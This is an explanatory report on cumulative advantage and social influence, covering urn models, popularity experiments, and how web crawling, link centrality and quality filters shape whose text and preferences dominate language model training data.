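# Cumulative advantage and whose preferences dominate language model training signals

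## Background: what cumulative advantage is and where a model's preferences come from

Cumulative advantage is a process in which having more of something makes it easier to gain still more. Sociologists first described it in scientific careers, where famous researchers get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. The pattern, also called the Matthew effect or "the rich get richer", appears in citations, web links and incomes too. It matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they learn their behavior from human choices, such as what people wrote, which pages they linked to and which answers they liked. Some people make many of these choices, while others make almost none. If having a lead also makes further gains easier, a model can reflect a small part of the public far more than the rest.

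### How human choices enter a model

Most of a model's training consists of predicting text. A developer collects the text with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves copies of what it finds. Much of this text is junk, so the developer applies quality filters, which are rules or small classifiers that keep some pages and drop others. The model then guesses the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) over and over, and training adjusts its internal numbers after each guess. Nobody labels opinions as good or bad at this stage, but the model gets more examples to imitate of views that fill many pages, and none of views that nobody wrote down or that the filters removed.

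Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that it updates ChatGPT by fine-tuning a base model on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", then applying reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. This fine-tuning is imitation, as pretraining is, but with hand-picked examples. When existing models write the examples, one model's habits can pass to the next without anyone choosing them again.

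In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scores well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores start with annotators, people who compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Annotators cannot judge every response that training produces, so the developer uses their recorded choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts a score for any response. The language model then trains against those predicted scores. Ordinary users also contribute. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals that shape ChatGPT's behaviour.

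Training signals are data used to teach a model which outputs to produce, such as text to imitate, votes, clicks, ratings and comparisons. Few of them come from a representative public. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies voting theory to model training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that a reward model has to generalize from responses that somebody judged to responses nobody has seen, from a curated set of prompts to whatever users ask, and from a small group of annotators to a much broader population. The standard method also treats annotators as interchangeable, so it counts disagreement between them as noise around one right answer. That works well enough when people mostly agree, but when they differ over values, fitting a single score determines whose preference wins, whether or not anyone intended it to.

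### From scientific fame to a general mechanism

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the Matthew effect its name in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given". Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, drew on interviews that Harriet Zuckerman had conducted with Nobel laureates. The laureates kept reporting that they received too much credit. When they published with junior colleagues, readers remembered the famous name, and when two scientists hit on the same idea independently, the better-known one usually got the recognition. (Twenty years later Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, conceded that he had relied on Zuckerman's material so heavily that the original paper should have carried her name too.)

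Advantage becomes cumulative when extra credit brings the means of earning more. Merton described how centres of proven excellence receive far larger resources for research, and how their prestige then attracts a disproportionate share of promising students. Six American universities produced 22 percent of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 percent of the doctoral graduates who went on to win Nobel prizes. Those universities probably both improved their students and picked the strongest ones, and the figures don't separate the two effects. In his later essay, Merton stressed that cumulative advantage is an ongoing process, not a single event. He also doubted that it continues for ever, and wrote that gaps widen "until dampened by countervailing processes".

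That essay describes something close to a natural experiment. The geneticists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two papers back to back and swapped the order of their names. Other scientists cited the paper with Hubby's name first about 310 times and the one with Lewontin's name first about 525 times. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the gap to the Matthew effect, because Lewontin was already well known to their audience of population geneticists. The comparison is not a clean test, because one paper described a method and the other reported results from using it.

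The historian of science Derek de Solla Price expressed the idea mathematically in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), starting from the observation that a much-cited paper is more likely to attract another citation than a little-cited one. The process can be illustrated with 1,000 urns, each holding one red ball and one black ball. Drawing a red ball counts as a success, and the ball goes back with an extra red one before the next draw. Drawing a black ball ends the draws from that urn. About half of the urns fail on the first draw. Of those that succeed, about two thirds succeed a second time, and about three quarters of those succeed a third time, because every success improves the odds. In general, about 1,000/(*n* + 1) urns reach at least *n* successes, so around ten reach 99 or more, even though all 1,000 were identical at the start.

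### The Pólya urn

Price adapted his urn from an older one named after the mathematician George Pólya. In Pólya's urn, two colours compete and each gain for one lowers the other's chances, whereas a failure in Price's urn has no further effect on the odds. Pólya's urn is therefore the better model of two answers or opinions competing for a share of the same signal.

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of drawing red twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of drawing blue twice is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. So after two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls.

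This holds however long the drawing goes on, and *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) shows why. Any particular order of *n* draws that contains *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders. The product of the two is 1/(*n* + 1), which does not depend on *k*, so every number of red draws is equally likely. Once the urn holds 100 balls, for example, it is as likely to contain one red ball as fifty. With further draws, the share of red settles to a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

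Tosses of a fair coin would end up very close to half and half every time. In the urn, one colour ends up with more than nine tenths of the balls in one run out of five, although neither colour is better. Someone who first saw the urn when it was 90 percent red might well conclude that red was better. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, remarks that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation of this random limit, and that researchers in several fields have rediscovered it under names such as "lock-in".

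The early draws mostly decide the outcome. The first one moves the share of red from a half to either two thirds or one third, while a draw from an urn of 1,000 balls moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This is path dependence, which means that the final outcome depends on early chance events and not only on the merits of what people choose. A head start helps but doesn't guarantee a majority. Mailler's formula for other starting mixes implies that an urn that starts with two red balls and one blue ends with a red majority in three runs out of four. An urn that starts with ten of each usually finishes fairly near an even split, because no single draw can move the share far.

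In this urn, a colour with 70 percent of the balls has a 70 percent chance of gaining the next one, so its lead in balls tends to grow while its share, on average, stays the same. The urn therefore preserves early luck but does not push the leader towards a monopoly, which requires stronger feedback. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (Perc, 2014) explains that when the rate of gain rises more than proportionally with what a competitor already has, a single competitor eventually takes nearly everything. When the rate rises less than proportionally, the differences stay milder.

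Feedback can also coexist with a fair result. In a variant that Pemantle attributes to Bernard Friedman, each draw adds some balls of the drawn colour and a smaller number of the other colour, and the share of red always returns to one half eventually, though this can take a very long time. If each draw adds three balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, a lopsided urn must grow about fourfold to halve its expected distance from an even split. If each draw adds a thousand balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the urn must double about five hundred times, which is impossible for any real process.

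### Preferential attachment in networks

The web grows much like the urn. In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), Barabási and Albert modelled a network that grows one page at a time. Each new page links to a few existing pages, and the chance that it picks a given page is proportional to the number of links that page already has. Under this rule, called preferential attachment, a page with forty links is ten times as likely to receive the next link as a page with four.

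In the model, a page's links grow with the square root of time, which gives older pages a lasting lead. If every new page brings five links, page 5 already has about 22 when page 95 arrives with its five. By the time the network has 9,500 pages, page 5 has about 218 links and page 95 has about 50. The ratio between them is the same, but the gap has grown from 17 links to 168, and the pages' content had no effect on this. Barabási and Albert also ran a variant in which new pages chose their links at random. Heavily linked pages almost disappeared, so growth alone does not produce them.

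*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that Price's model already contained the same mechanism. A very unequal distribution of links is weak evidence that the mechanism was at work, though researchers often rely on it. Perc points out that many other processes generate the same distribution, and that a test of preferential attachment needs data over time, showing whether those who have more also gain faster. He describes such a test by the physicist Mark Newman, who found that a scientist's chance of acquiring a new collaborator rises almost in proportion to the number of past collaborators, up to about 150 in physics. Part of this pattern may still come from differences between people rather than from feedback, because sociable scientists gain collaborators quickly at every stage of their careers.

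### Three sources of imbalance

Suppose 60 percent of the public prefers short answers from a chatbot and 40 percent prefers long ones, but a finished model gives short answers nearly every time. This could have happened in at least three ways.

One kind of imbalance may be serious but stays fixed. For example, a developer might recruit annotators in a place where almost everyone likes short answers, and the model faithfully reflects that preference. If the developer recruits there again next year, the skew will be just as large as before.

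Another is amplification in a single pass. Here the annotators match the public exactly, 60 to 40 in favour of short answers, and the reward model scores short answers slightly higher. Halpern and colleagues note that when training optimises strongly for reward, even a small gap in reward can shift a large amount of probability from one response to another. Nearly all of the output then matches the preference of the 60 percent majority. There is no feedback loop, and a second run with the same annotators and settings would give much the same result.

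The remaining possibility is feedback across rounds. The model's short answers spread over the web, the next developer collects them as training text, and annotators who have grown used to short answers favor them slightly more often. The share of short answers in one round therefore raises their share in the next. Only this feedback is cumulative advantage in the strict sense, which is how this report uses the term from here on.

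The three can also combine. A single pass amplifies once, but if the amplified output becomes part of the next round's data, each round amplifies again from a higher starting point.

We can't distinguish these cases by looking at the finished model, because it gives too many short answers in each. *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis* (Bask and Bask, 2015) makes a similar point about inequality between people, arguing that one should measure the process that generates it as well as the unequal result. (Bask and Bask use "cumulative advantage" for a rise within one person's life and "Matthew mechanism" for the widening of gaps between people.) Another way to distinguish the cases is to imagine rerunning the process from the same start. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (The New York Times, 2007), the sociologist Duncan Watts argued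 that if history ran many times with the same artists and the same tastes, different stars would emerge. Different winners from the same start suggest that feedback acted on early luck, but getting the same winner every time does not rule feedback out, since a large enough head start or real merit can make the outcome predictable.

### Effective weight

All three processes change how much a person's preferences influence the trained model. The effective weight of a person or group is their share of that influence divided by their share of the population. A group that makes up a fifth of the population but has a twentieth of the influence has an effective weight of one quarter.

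A group can make up much of the population but have little influence on the training signal. Its members may write little online, or write in a language that the developer's filters handle badly. They may never see an advertisement for annotation work. Even if they take part in proportion to their numbers, the answer they prefer may never appear among the candidate responses, so they have to choose between two they do not want. And if they are often in the minority, a method that keeps only the majority's choice will repeatedly discard theirs. Conversely, one annotator who labels thousands of comparisons can outweigh many people who label none.

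The number of comparisons a group contributes is therefore only a rough guide to its influence. In the example above, a group that supplied 40 percent of the comparisons had almost no effect on the length of the answers. Agreement with the finished model is also a poor guide, since someone who took no part may like its answers because the majority happened to share their taste. A better measure is how the model would have differed if the group's preferences had been different or absent, but determining this properly would mean training the model again.

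Measuring effective weight does not settle what it should be. One standard is to give every person equal weight, which has the appeal of one person, one vote, but it requires deciding whether to count a product's users, a country's residents, or everyone. Another is to give more weight to people who use a model or bear the consequences of its answers, or to people with relevant knowledge when the question is medical or technical. A third is to give communities equal weight, so that a small language group counts as much as a large one.

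## Experiments on social influence: how far popularity reflects preference

Developers use votes and similar counts to select training text and to reward models, assuming that popular items are the ones people like. But a lucky start can also make an item popular. Researchers can't rerun the history of a real website to check, so they have run small artificial markets several times from the same starting point and given randomly chosen items on real websites a fake early lead.

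### Eight histories of the same songs

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called Music Lab, which offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of its 14,341 participants came from a site popular with American teenagers. A participant who clicked on a song heard it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it for free. About a fifth of the participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site assigned everyone else at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Each world's download counts started at zero.

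A song's quality was its share of downloads in the independent condition, the group without counts. Quality here means only how much this audience liked the song when nobody could see anyone else's choices.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid, randomly ordered for each participant. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

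The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, *G*. If *m*ᵢ is song *i*'s share of downloads and there are *S* songs, *G* is the sum of |*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ| over all ordered pairs of songs, divided by 2*S*. It is 0 when all songs do equally well and close to 1 when one song gets every download. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that, without visible download counts, *G* was 0.24 in the grid version and 0.19 in the column version. With counts, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight grid worlds and from 0.45 to 0.56 across the eight ranked column worlds, so every ranked world was more unequal than any grid world. In both versions, inequality had levelled off by the end, much as the share of red balls settles in Pólya's urn.

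To measure unpredictability, the researchers took the difference in each song's share between two worlds, averaged it over all 28 pairs of worlds, and then averaged over the songs. Even without social influence, the worlds would have differed somewhat because they contained different people. To allow for this, the researchers split the independent group at random into two halves, measured the difference between the halves, and repeated the split 1,000 times. The worlds differed more from one another than the halves did. Ranking the songs raised unpredictability by about another 50 percent, though this increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

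The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts wrote in The New York Times that one song, ranked 26th of 48 in quality, came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs also varied most in their share of downloads, so it was easier to predict a failure than a hit. Knowing every song's quality exactly would reduce the error in predicting shares in a ranked world by only 16 percent, compared with guessing that all 48 songs would do equally well.

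### Listening and liking

Download counts might have changed which songs people tried, or what they thought of a song after hearing it.

The effect on listening was large. In the grid version, participants who saw counts had about a 20 percent chance of listening to the most popular song in their world, and a 7 percent chance for a song of average popularity. In the ranked version, the chances were nearly 50 percent and about 5 percent. The median participant played one song and downloaded nothing.

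Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and modelled the decision to try a song separately from the decision to download it. Social influence affected only the decision to try. On this account, popular songs got more downloads because more people heard them, not because participants copied one another's taste, so early leads grew mainly through exposure.

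If that is right, luck should matter less when people try more songs, and a replication fits this. Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people from an unrelated earlier study. These participants were older, more international and more often male than those in the original ranked version, and each listened to about twice as many songs. Outcomes in the two worlds with visible counts were about as unequal as before but more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed. However, they could not separate its effect from those of the other differences between the audiences, and with two worlds they had only one pair of histories to compare.

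The replication's results are also consistent with some imitation. Participants who saw counts downloaded 19 percent of the songs they played, compared with 14 percent for those who did not. The counts may have made people a little more willing to download, or may have led them to better songs.

The older audience had different tastes. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight ranked worlds of the original experiment, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Popularity with one audience was almost useless for predicting popularity with the other. Compared with guessing that all songs would do equally well, it reduced the error by 2 percent in one direction and increased it by 3 percent in the other. Each count reflected chance as well as the audience's taste. Salganik and Watts call this comparison only suggestive, but it is a warning for anyone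 who collects votes in one community to train a model for another.

Averaging over many histories removes much of the luck. A song's average rank over the eight grid worlds correlated at 0.93 with its average rank over the eight ranked worlds, whose participants came from the same teenage site. On a real website, we can observe only one history, so we can't average out the luck this way.

### False download counts

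In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts also tested whether songs falsely shown as popular could become popular. They first let songs build up real download counts and then reversed the order, so that the most popular song appeared least popular, the second most popular appeared second to last, and so on. Later participants saw this false ranking, and their own downloads added to the counts.

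For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Songs given an undeserved lead kept attracting downloads, while songs that had lost their place mostly stayed behind. The very best songs eventually recovered, so the reversed chart as a whole did not last. Participants who saw false counts also downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the chart led them to songs they liked less.

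### One random vote

The Music Lab researchers controlled everything, including the number of songs. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied the same question on a working social news website. They randomly assigned more than 100,000 comments to receive one false up-vote, one false down-vote, or neither when posted, according to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*.

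The up-vote raised the likelihood of further positive ratings by 32 percent and the final rating by 25 percent on average. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) points out that the site listed comments by recency, not by votes, so better visibility on the page cannot easily explain these increases. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary for general readers, Taylor (2013) describes what the team found when it looked for other causes. The false votes drew attention and prompted more voting, but there was little evidence that they attracted a different kind of voter. The same groups of users gave a larger proportion of up-votes. So people partly changed their opinions, or at least the opinions they expressed. Krumme and colleagues did not find this kind of imitation in Music Lab.

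The false down-vote made further down-votes more likely, but it also prompted up-votes from users who seemed to be correcting an unfair rating. These effects roughly cancelled out, and the final scores did not differ significantly from those of untouched comments.

Glenski and Weninger got a different result on Reddit, where users vote posts up or down. A post's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes, and a higher score generally gives it a better position. Over five months, a program randomly gave an up-vote to about a third of 93,019 new posts, a down-vote to another third, and no vote to the rest. It recorded each post's score four days later, and the researchers removed their own vote. On average, the up-vote raised final scores by 11 percent and the down-vote lowered them by 5 percent.

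The effect behind those averages was uneven. Most posts ended with a score of 2 or less regardless of how they were treated. An earlier report on the same data, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, shows that the up-vote did not change the median score. It mattered most for posts that were already going to do well. A post with the extra vote was 8 percent more likely than an untouched one to reach a score of 1,000, and 25 percent more likely to reach 2,000.

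Glenski and Weninger attribute most of this to visibility. An extra vote moves a post up the page, where more people see it, and most Reddit votes are positive. That is plausible, but voters could see the score as well as the position, so some of the effect may be imitation. The researchers also expected an immediate vote to have a larger effect than one cast an hour later, but for posts the delay made little difference, which is puzzling.

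For comments, the results were nearly the reverse of what Muchnik and colleagues had found. An up-vote had no significant effect on the average score, while a down-vote lowered it by 37 percent. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments under a post by default, so in a long thread one down-vote could hide a comment. This may explain why the two sites differed, since users can't correct an unfair down-vote on a comment they never see.

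The result for comments needs some caution. Each comment was supposed to have the same chance of receiving an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, but the up-vote group contained 35,704 comments and the control group only 28,952. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large, so something other than the random assignment probably affected which comments entered the analysis.

### Giving people success at random

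An early advantage larger than a single vote might be expected to have a larger effect. In 2014 Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues gave early success to randomly chosen people and projects on four websites. Healy's *success breeds success up to a point* (2014) quotes their results at length.

On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, researchers picked 200 projects that had no backers and donated to half of them. Of the projects that got a donation, 70 percent went on to attract other donors, compared with 39 percent of the rest. On the review site Epinions, the researchers took 305 new reviews that they judged very helpful and gave only some of them that rating. Two weeks later, the reviews they had rated had an average of 14.9 further positive ratings, compared with 11.4 for the others. Productive Wikipedia editors who received an award from the researchers also went on to collect more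 awards from other editors.

The team then varied the size of the gift on Kickstarter. At least one other person later funded 32 percent of the projects that received no gift, 74 percent of those that received 1 percent of their funding goal from one donor, and 87 percent of those that received 4 percent from four donors. The first donor made a large difference, but the additional effect of the next three was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that the feedback is weaker than in Pólya's urn, where each extra ball adds to the advantage. The measure may exaggerate this weakness, though, because it counts only whether a project attracted any further donor, which leaves little room for an increase above 74 percent. Van de Rijt and his colleagues concluded that cumulative advantage alone may not produce the extreme inequality often attributed to it.

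The weakest result came from the petition site Change.org, where a dozen extra signatures raised the average number of later signatures from 1.74 to 2.32, a difference that was not statistically significant. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, therefore tried again with 400 petitions they wrote themselves, all about economic inequality in American states. Each began with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers. Even 59 signatures were too few to put a petition on the site's list of popular petitions, so the starting number could affect what visitors saw on the petition but not how many visitors came.

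With visibility held constant in this way, the effect was very small. Petitions that began with 5 signatures gained 0.47 more on average, and those that began with 59 gained 0.81. About 150 starting signatures would be needed to gain one more. These figures exclude people who signed more than one of the petitions, including one who signed 321 of the 400. When these people were included, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Van de Rijt and colleagues note that signatures from friends would probably carry more weight than signatures from strangers, and that popular petitions normally gain visibility as well. Compared with the 25 percent gain on the news site, their result shows that the strength of imitation varies a great deal between settings.

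### Comparing Reddit scores with independent judgements

These experiments show that luck affects popularity, but not how much an ordinary score reflects preference. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) measured this directly with an online game. Each round showed two images from the same section of Reddit. Before seeing the scores, players chose the image they preferred and guessed which had scored higher. The 2,660 players made 20,674 judgements of 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair.

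Most players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68 percent of the pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. View counts on the hosting site Imgur predicted the majority's preference no better, at 65 percent. When one image scored in the top 5 percent of its section and the other in the bottom half, most players preferred the higher-scoring one nearly 90 percent of the time. Within the top quarter of scores, differences in score had almost no relation to which image players preferred.

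Some of the misses were on pairs of images where players split almost evenly. But even when players largely agreed, the image with the higher Reddit score was their favourite only about 75 percent of the time.

The scores were a much poorer guide to individuals, whose own choices matched the higher-scoring image in only 54 percent of cases. Players agreed little to begin with, reaching moderate consensus on only a tenth of the pairs. A score can therefore identify what most people like but be of very little use for predicting what a particular person likes.

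The nearly 90 percent figure is less certain than the overall result because few pairs had such wide gaps. Glenski and colleagues also left out pairs in which both images had low or middling scores, after early testers complained that these were too hard. Many players came from a section of Reddit devoted to games, and their taste may have differed from the taste of the people who voted on the images. Such a difference would lower the match between scores and players' preferences even if the original votes had been independent.

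### What a vote count supports

A vote count reflects visibility and imitation as well as preference. How well two counts show which item people prefer depends mostly on the gap between them. If the same audience had a similar chance to see both items, and one has thousands of votes while the other has three, most people probably prefer the first. If the counts are 900 and 700, the order could easily have been reversed. A low count is especially hard to interpret because people may have disliked the item or hardly anyone may have seen it.

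Popularity also depends on who votes. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger roughly estimated that only 0.25 percent of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. Fewer still vote early. In the questionnaire that followed GuessTheKarma, 63 percent of respondents said they voted on posts, but only 13 percent said they voted on the page for new posts. People who vote there help decide what everyone else sees, so they have more influence than their number of votes suggests. This influence is easy to overlook because the final score counts early and late votes equally.

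Much of this evidence concerns choices among songs and pictures, which people can make quickly and cannot get wrong. With text, a reader may vote for a long answer without finishing it, whereas Music Lab participants had to play a song before they could download it. If an answer is false, knowledgeable readers might correct its undeserved lead, as users of the news site corrected unfair down-votes, or readers who cannot check it might rely on the vote count even more. None of these experiments tested which happens. The studies of comments did involve text, but a vote on a comment may express agreement or amusement as much as a judgement of quality. Muchnik and colleagues found that the effect of a false up-vote depended on the topic, so a single correction for herding would not suit all text.

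The findings also apply only where people can see earlier choices or where those choices affect what they see. An annotator who compares two responses without knowing how anyone else judged them is in much the same position as a GuessTheKarma player. The annotator is not copying other people's judgements, although their own can still be unrepresentative.

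## Web links and quality filters: which text is collected and kept

Most of the text that language models learn to imitate comes from web pages copied by a crawler. Whether a page ends up in the training data depends largely on who has linked to it and how closely it resembles text that a developer already considers good. The main supplier is Common Crawl, a foundation that has published more than 90 snapshots of the web since 2013, each covering 2 to 3 billion pages. As Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, no filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched, so Common Crawl's choices limit every dataset made from its archive.

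### How links steer the crawl

Common Crawl cannot fetch every page it knows of, so it allocates its visits mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to all other sites along the web's links. For a site *x*, harmonic centrality is the sum of 1/*d*(*y*, *x*) over every other site *y*, where *d*(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links leading from *y* to *x*. A site that links directly to *x* adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to *x* adds nothing.

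Suppose 1,000 sites link to a newspaper, and the newspaper links to a new blog. The blog scores 1 for the newspaper and 1/2 for each of the 1,000 sites that link to the newspaper, for a total of 501. A second blog has links from ten sites that nobody links to, and it scores 10. One link from a prominent site can raise a score more than hundreds of links from obscure ones, so the people who run prominent sites have a lot of influence over what Common Crawl collects.

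The score influences which sites the crawler visits and how many pages it takes from each. Paris and colleagues, who work at Common Crawl, explain that each month's list of pages comes from the previous crawl's database, ranked by centrality. Links on the newly fetched pages then lead the crawler to new addresses. A site with many incoming links today is therefore more likely to have its pages copied next month, and the sites it links to become easier to find.

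The ranking changes slowly. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), another study from Common Crawl, compared sites' centrality ranks with their ranks up to 15 months later. It found correlations of at least 0.85, where 1 means an identical order.

The archive shows similar persistence. Paris and colleagues modelled the web as an urn from which each crawl draws a sample, while some sites vanish and new ones replace them. Unlike Pólya's urn, this one has no reinforcement. A single survival rate for all sites did not fit the 51 crawls they studied from 2020 to 2025. Assuming a permanent core of about 40 percent of web domains, present in every crawl, fitted the data much better. Since each crawl misses some of the other domains, the core makes up more than 40 percent of any one snapshot, or about 46 percent if a crawl reaches 78 percent of the rest, as their estimates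 suggest.

The evidence so far suggests that the crawl gives well-linked sites a lasting lead, but nobody has shown that it makes the lead grow, as cumulative advantage in the strict sense requires. Common Crawl designed its crawler to favor well-linked sites. For the advantage to build on itself, being collected would also have to bring a site more links. That could happen if, for instance, chatbots trained on a site's text mention the site and their users then link to it. Neither study measures this, and the core may persist simply because large, well-run sites stay online.

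### Links as a guide to useful text

In Ostendorff's simulation, crawling well-linked sites first did not reliably collect more high-quality pages than crawling sites in random order, which weakens the case for rationing by links. The simulation used about 3 million pages that Common Crawl had already fetched from 532,628 sites, and each of several crawlers could take 10 percent of the pages. One crawler visited sites in random order and another in order of centrality, while an ideal crawler used advance information about which sites had the largest share of high-quality pages. Depending on the measure of quality, the centrality order collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as the random order, and the ideal crawler collected 4 to 8 times as many. Ordering by centrality also drew pages from a much narrower part of the web, cutting the number of top-level domains (endings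 such as .com or .uk) from 422 to 223.

"High quality" here means only that an automatic classifier gave a page a high score, and scores differ between classifiers. One popular classifier, described below, gave the typical non-English site a score of 0.29 and the typical English site 0.0005, while another scored English sites higher. Judged by the first classifier's scores, following links was worse than choosing sites at random. The simulation also leaves out any site so poorly linked that Common Crawl never reached it.

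Ostendorff then compared the share of each site's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched with the share that passed a quality filter. Across 5.7 million sites, the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.08). If a site's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones, a single crawl missed about 58 million high-quality pages. News publishers and scholarly repositories were prominent among the affected sites. Sites ending in .uk made up 6 percent of the total but had 23 percent of the missing pages. Ostendorff does not call this a defect, because Common Crawl set out to sample the web broadly for many uses, including model training.

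A crawler could instead fetch three pages from each site, score them with quality classifiers, and fetch more from the sites that score well. In simulation, this method collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as visiting every site to the same depth. But it would shift the advantage from sites that attract links to sites that the classifiers score highly. Ostendorff warns that it could reduce the share of text from languages, regions and kinds of writing that the classifiers score poorly.

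Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, trained models on text from different parts of the link network. They ranked sites by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a site lies on the shortest route between two others. Facebook, Google and YouTube ranked near the top, and sites such as a small dance-film company's ranked at the bottom. Their method, WebGraphMix, takes half of the training text from the most central sites and half from the most peripheral. A model with 1.4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) averaged 41.4 percent on 23 tests when trained on this mixture and 39.8 percent when trained on a uniform sample.

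The mixture also did better than central or peripheral text alone. Peripheral text raised the score on science and factual knowledge from 34.2 to 35.4 percent, while central text lowered it slightly, to 33.9. This suggests that poorly linked sites contain knowledge that a selection of well-linked ones would lose. The mixture's benefit needs more testing, since the best mixture gained only 0.1 points in a model about a third of the size. A quality filter that used no link information scored 42.3 percent, higher than the mixture, and the two together reached 43.8. The uniform sample also came from Common Crawl, so links had already influenced the baseline. The tests measure whether a model can answer questions and solve problems, so a community's opinions could disappear from the training text without changing the scores.

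### How a learned filter works

After collecting web pages, many developers filter them with a small classifier. They train it to distinguish examples of the text they want from ordinary web text, often using the words and word pairs on the page. The classifier scores every page, and the developers keep those above a cut-off. Quality here means resemblance to the chosen examples, so the people who wrote those examples influence which of everyone else's pages are kept. Their influence depends little on how much they wrote.

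Some early filters relied on votes. For WebText, the training data of its 2019 model GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three up-votes, which Reddit calls karma. Scores are least informative near such a low threshold. In the Reddit experiment described earlier, most posts finished with a score of 2 or less, so a single vote could decide whether a page was included. The voters were also unrepresentative of the public. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) cite a 2016 survey in which 71 percent of Reddit users were male and 59 percent were between 18 and 29. They also examined a public replica of WebText and found that 1 percent of its domains supplied 75 percent of the documents. British and American news organisations such as the BBC and The Guardian contributed the most.

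For GPT-3, OpenAI used text of this kind, along with Wikipedia and books, as examples of good text to train a filter. Reddit votes could therefore affect whether the filter kept pages that no Reddit user had seen. To find out whose writing this filter rated highly, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because they could match each school to official statistics about its area.

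Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each factor had a modest effect. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in a newspaper's average score, as was an increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree. All the measured characteristics of schools and their areas together accounted for 14 percent of the variation between newspapers. The subject of an article mattered far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by about 5 points.

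The results fit a filter that favors text that sounds like professional news, though school newspapers are a narrow sample and the schools in the study all used the same website template. The filter did not favor accuracy, as Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between its scores for reliable and unreliable news outlets.

### The DCLM filter and its critics

A later filter, described in *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), draws on a different part of Reddit. Its good examples were high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a forum where users explain things in simple terms, and OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by an earlier language model. The team trained classifiers on about 200,000 good examples and as many ordinary web pages, then kept the top 10 percent of documents. The filter and the resulting dataset are usually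 known as DCLM.

Li and colleagues had practical reasons for choosing these examples. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 on their main group of tests when they used them, 35.7 when they used Wikipedia instead, and 37.5 with a mixture like the one for GPT-3. They also tried selecting pages by PageRank, Google's link-based score, but this did worse than their starting dataset. A clear explanation in answer to a question is probably close to what scores well on these tests. Even so, what a fairly small group of forum users wrote and voted for helped set the standard for a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

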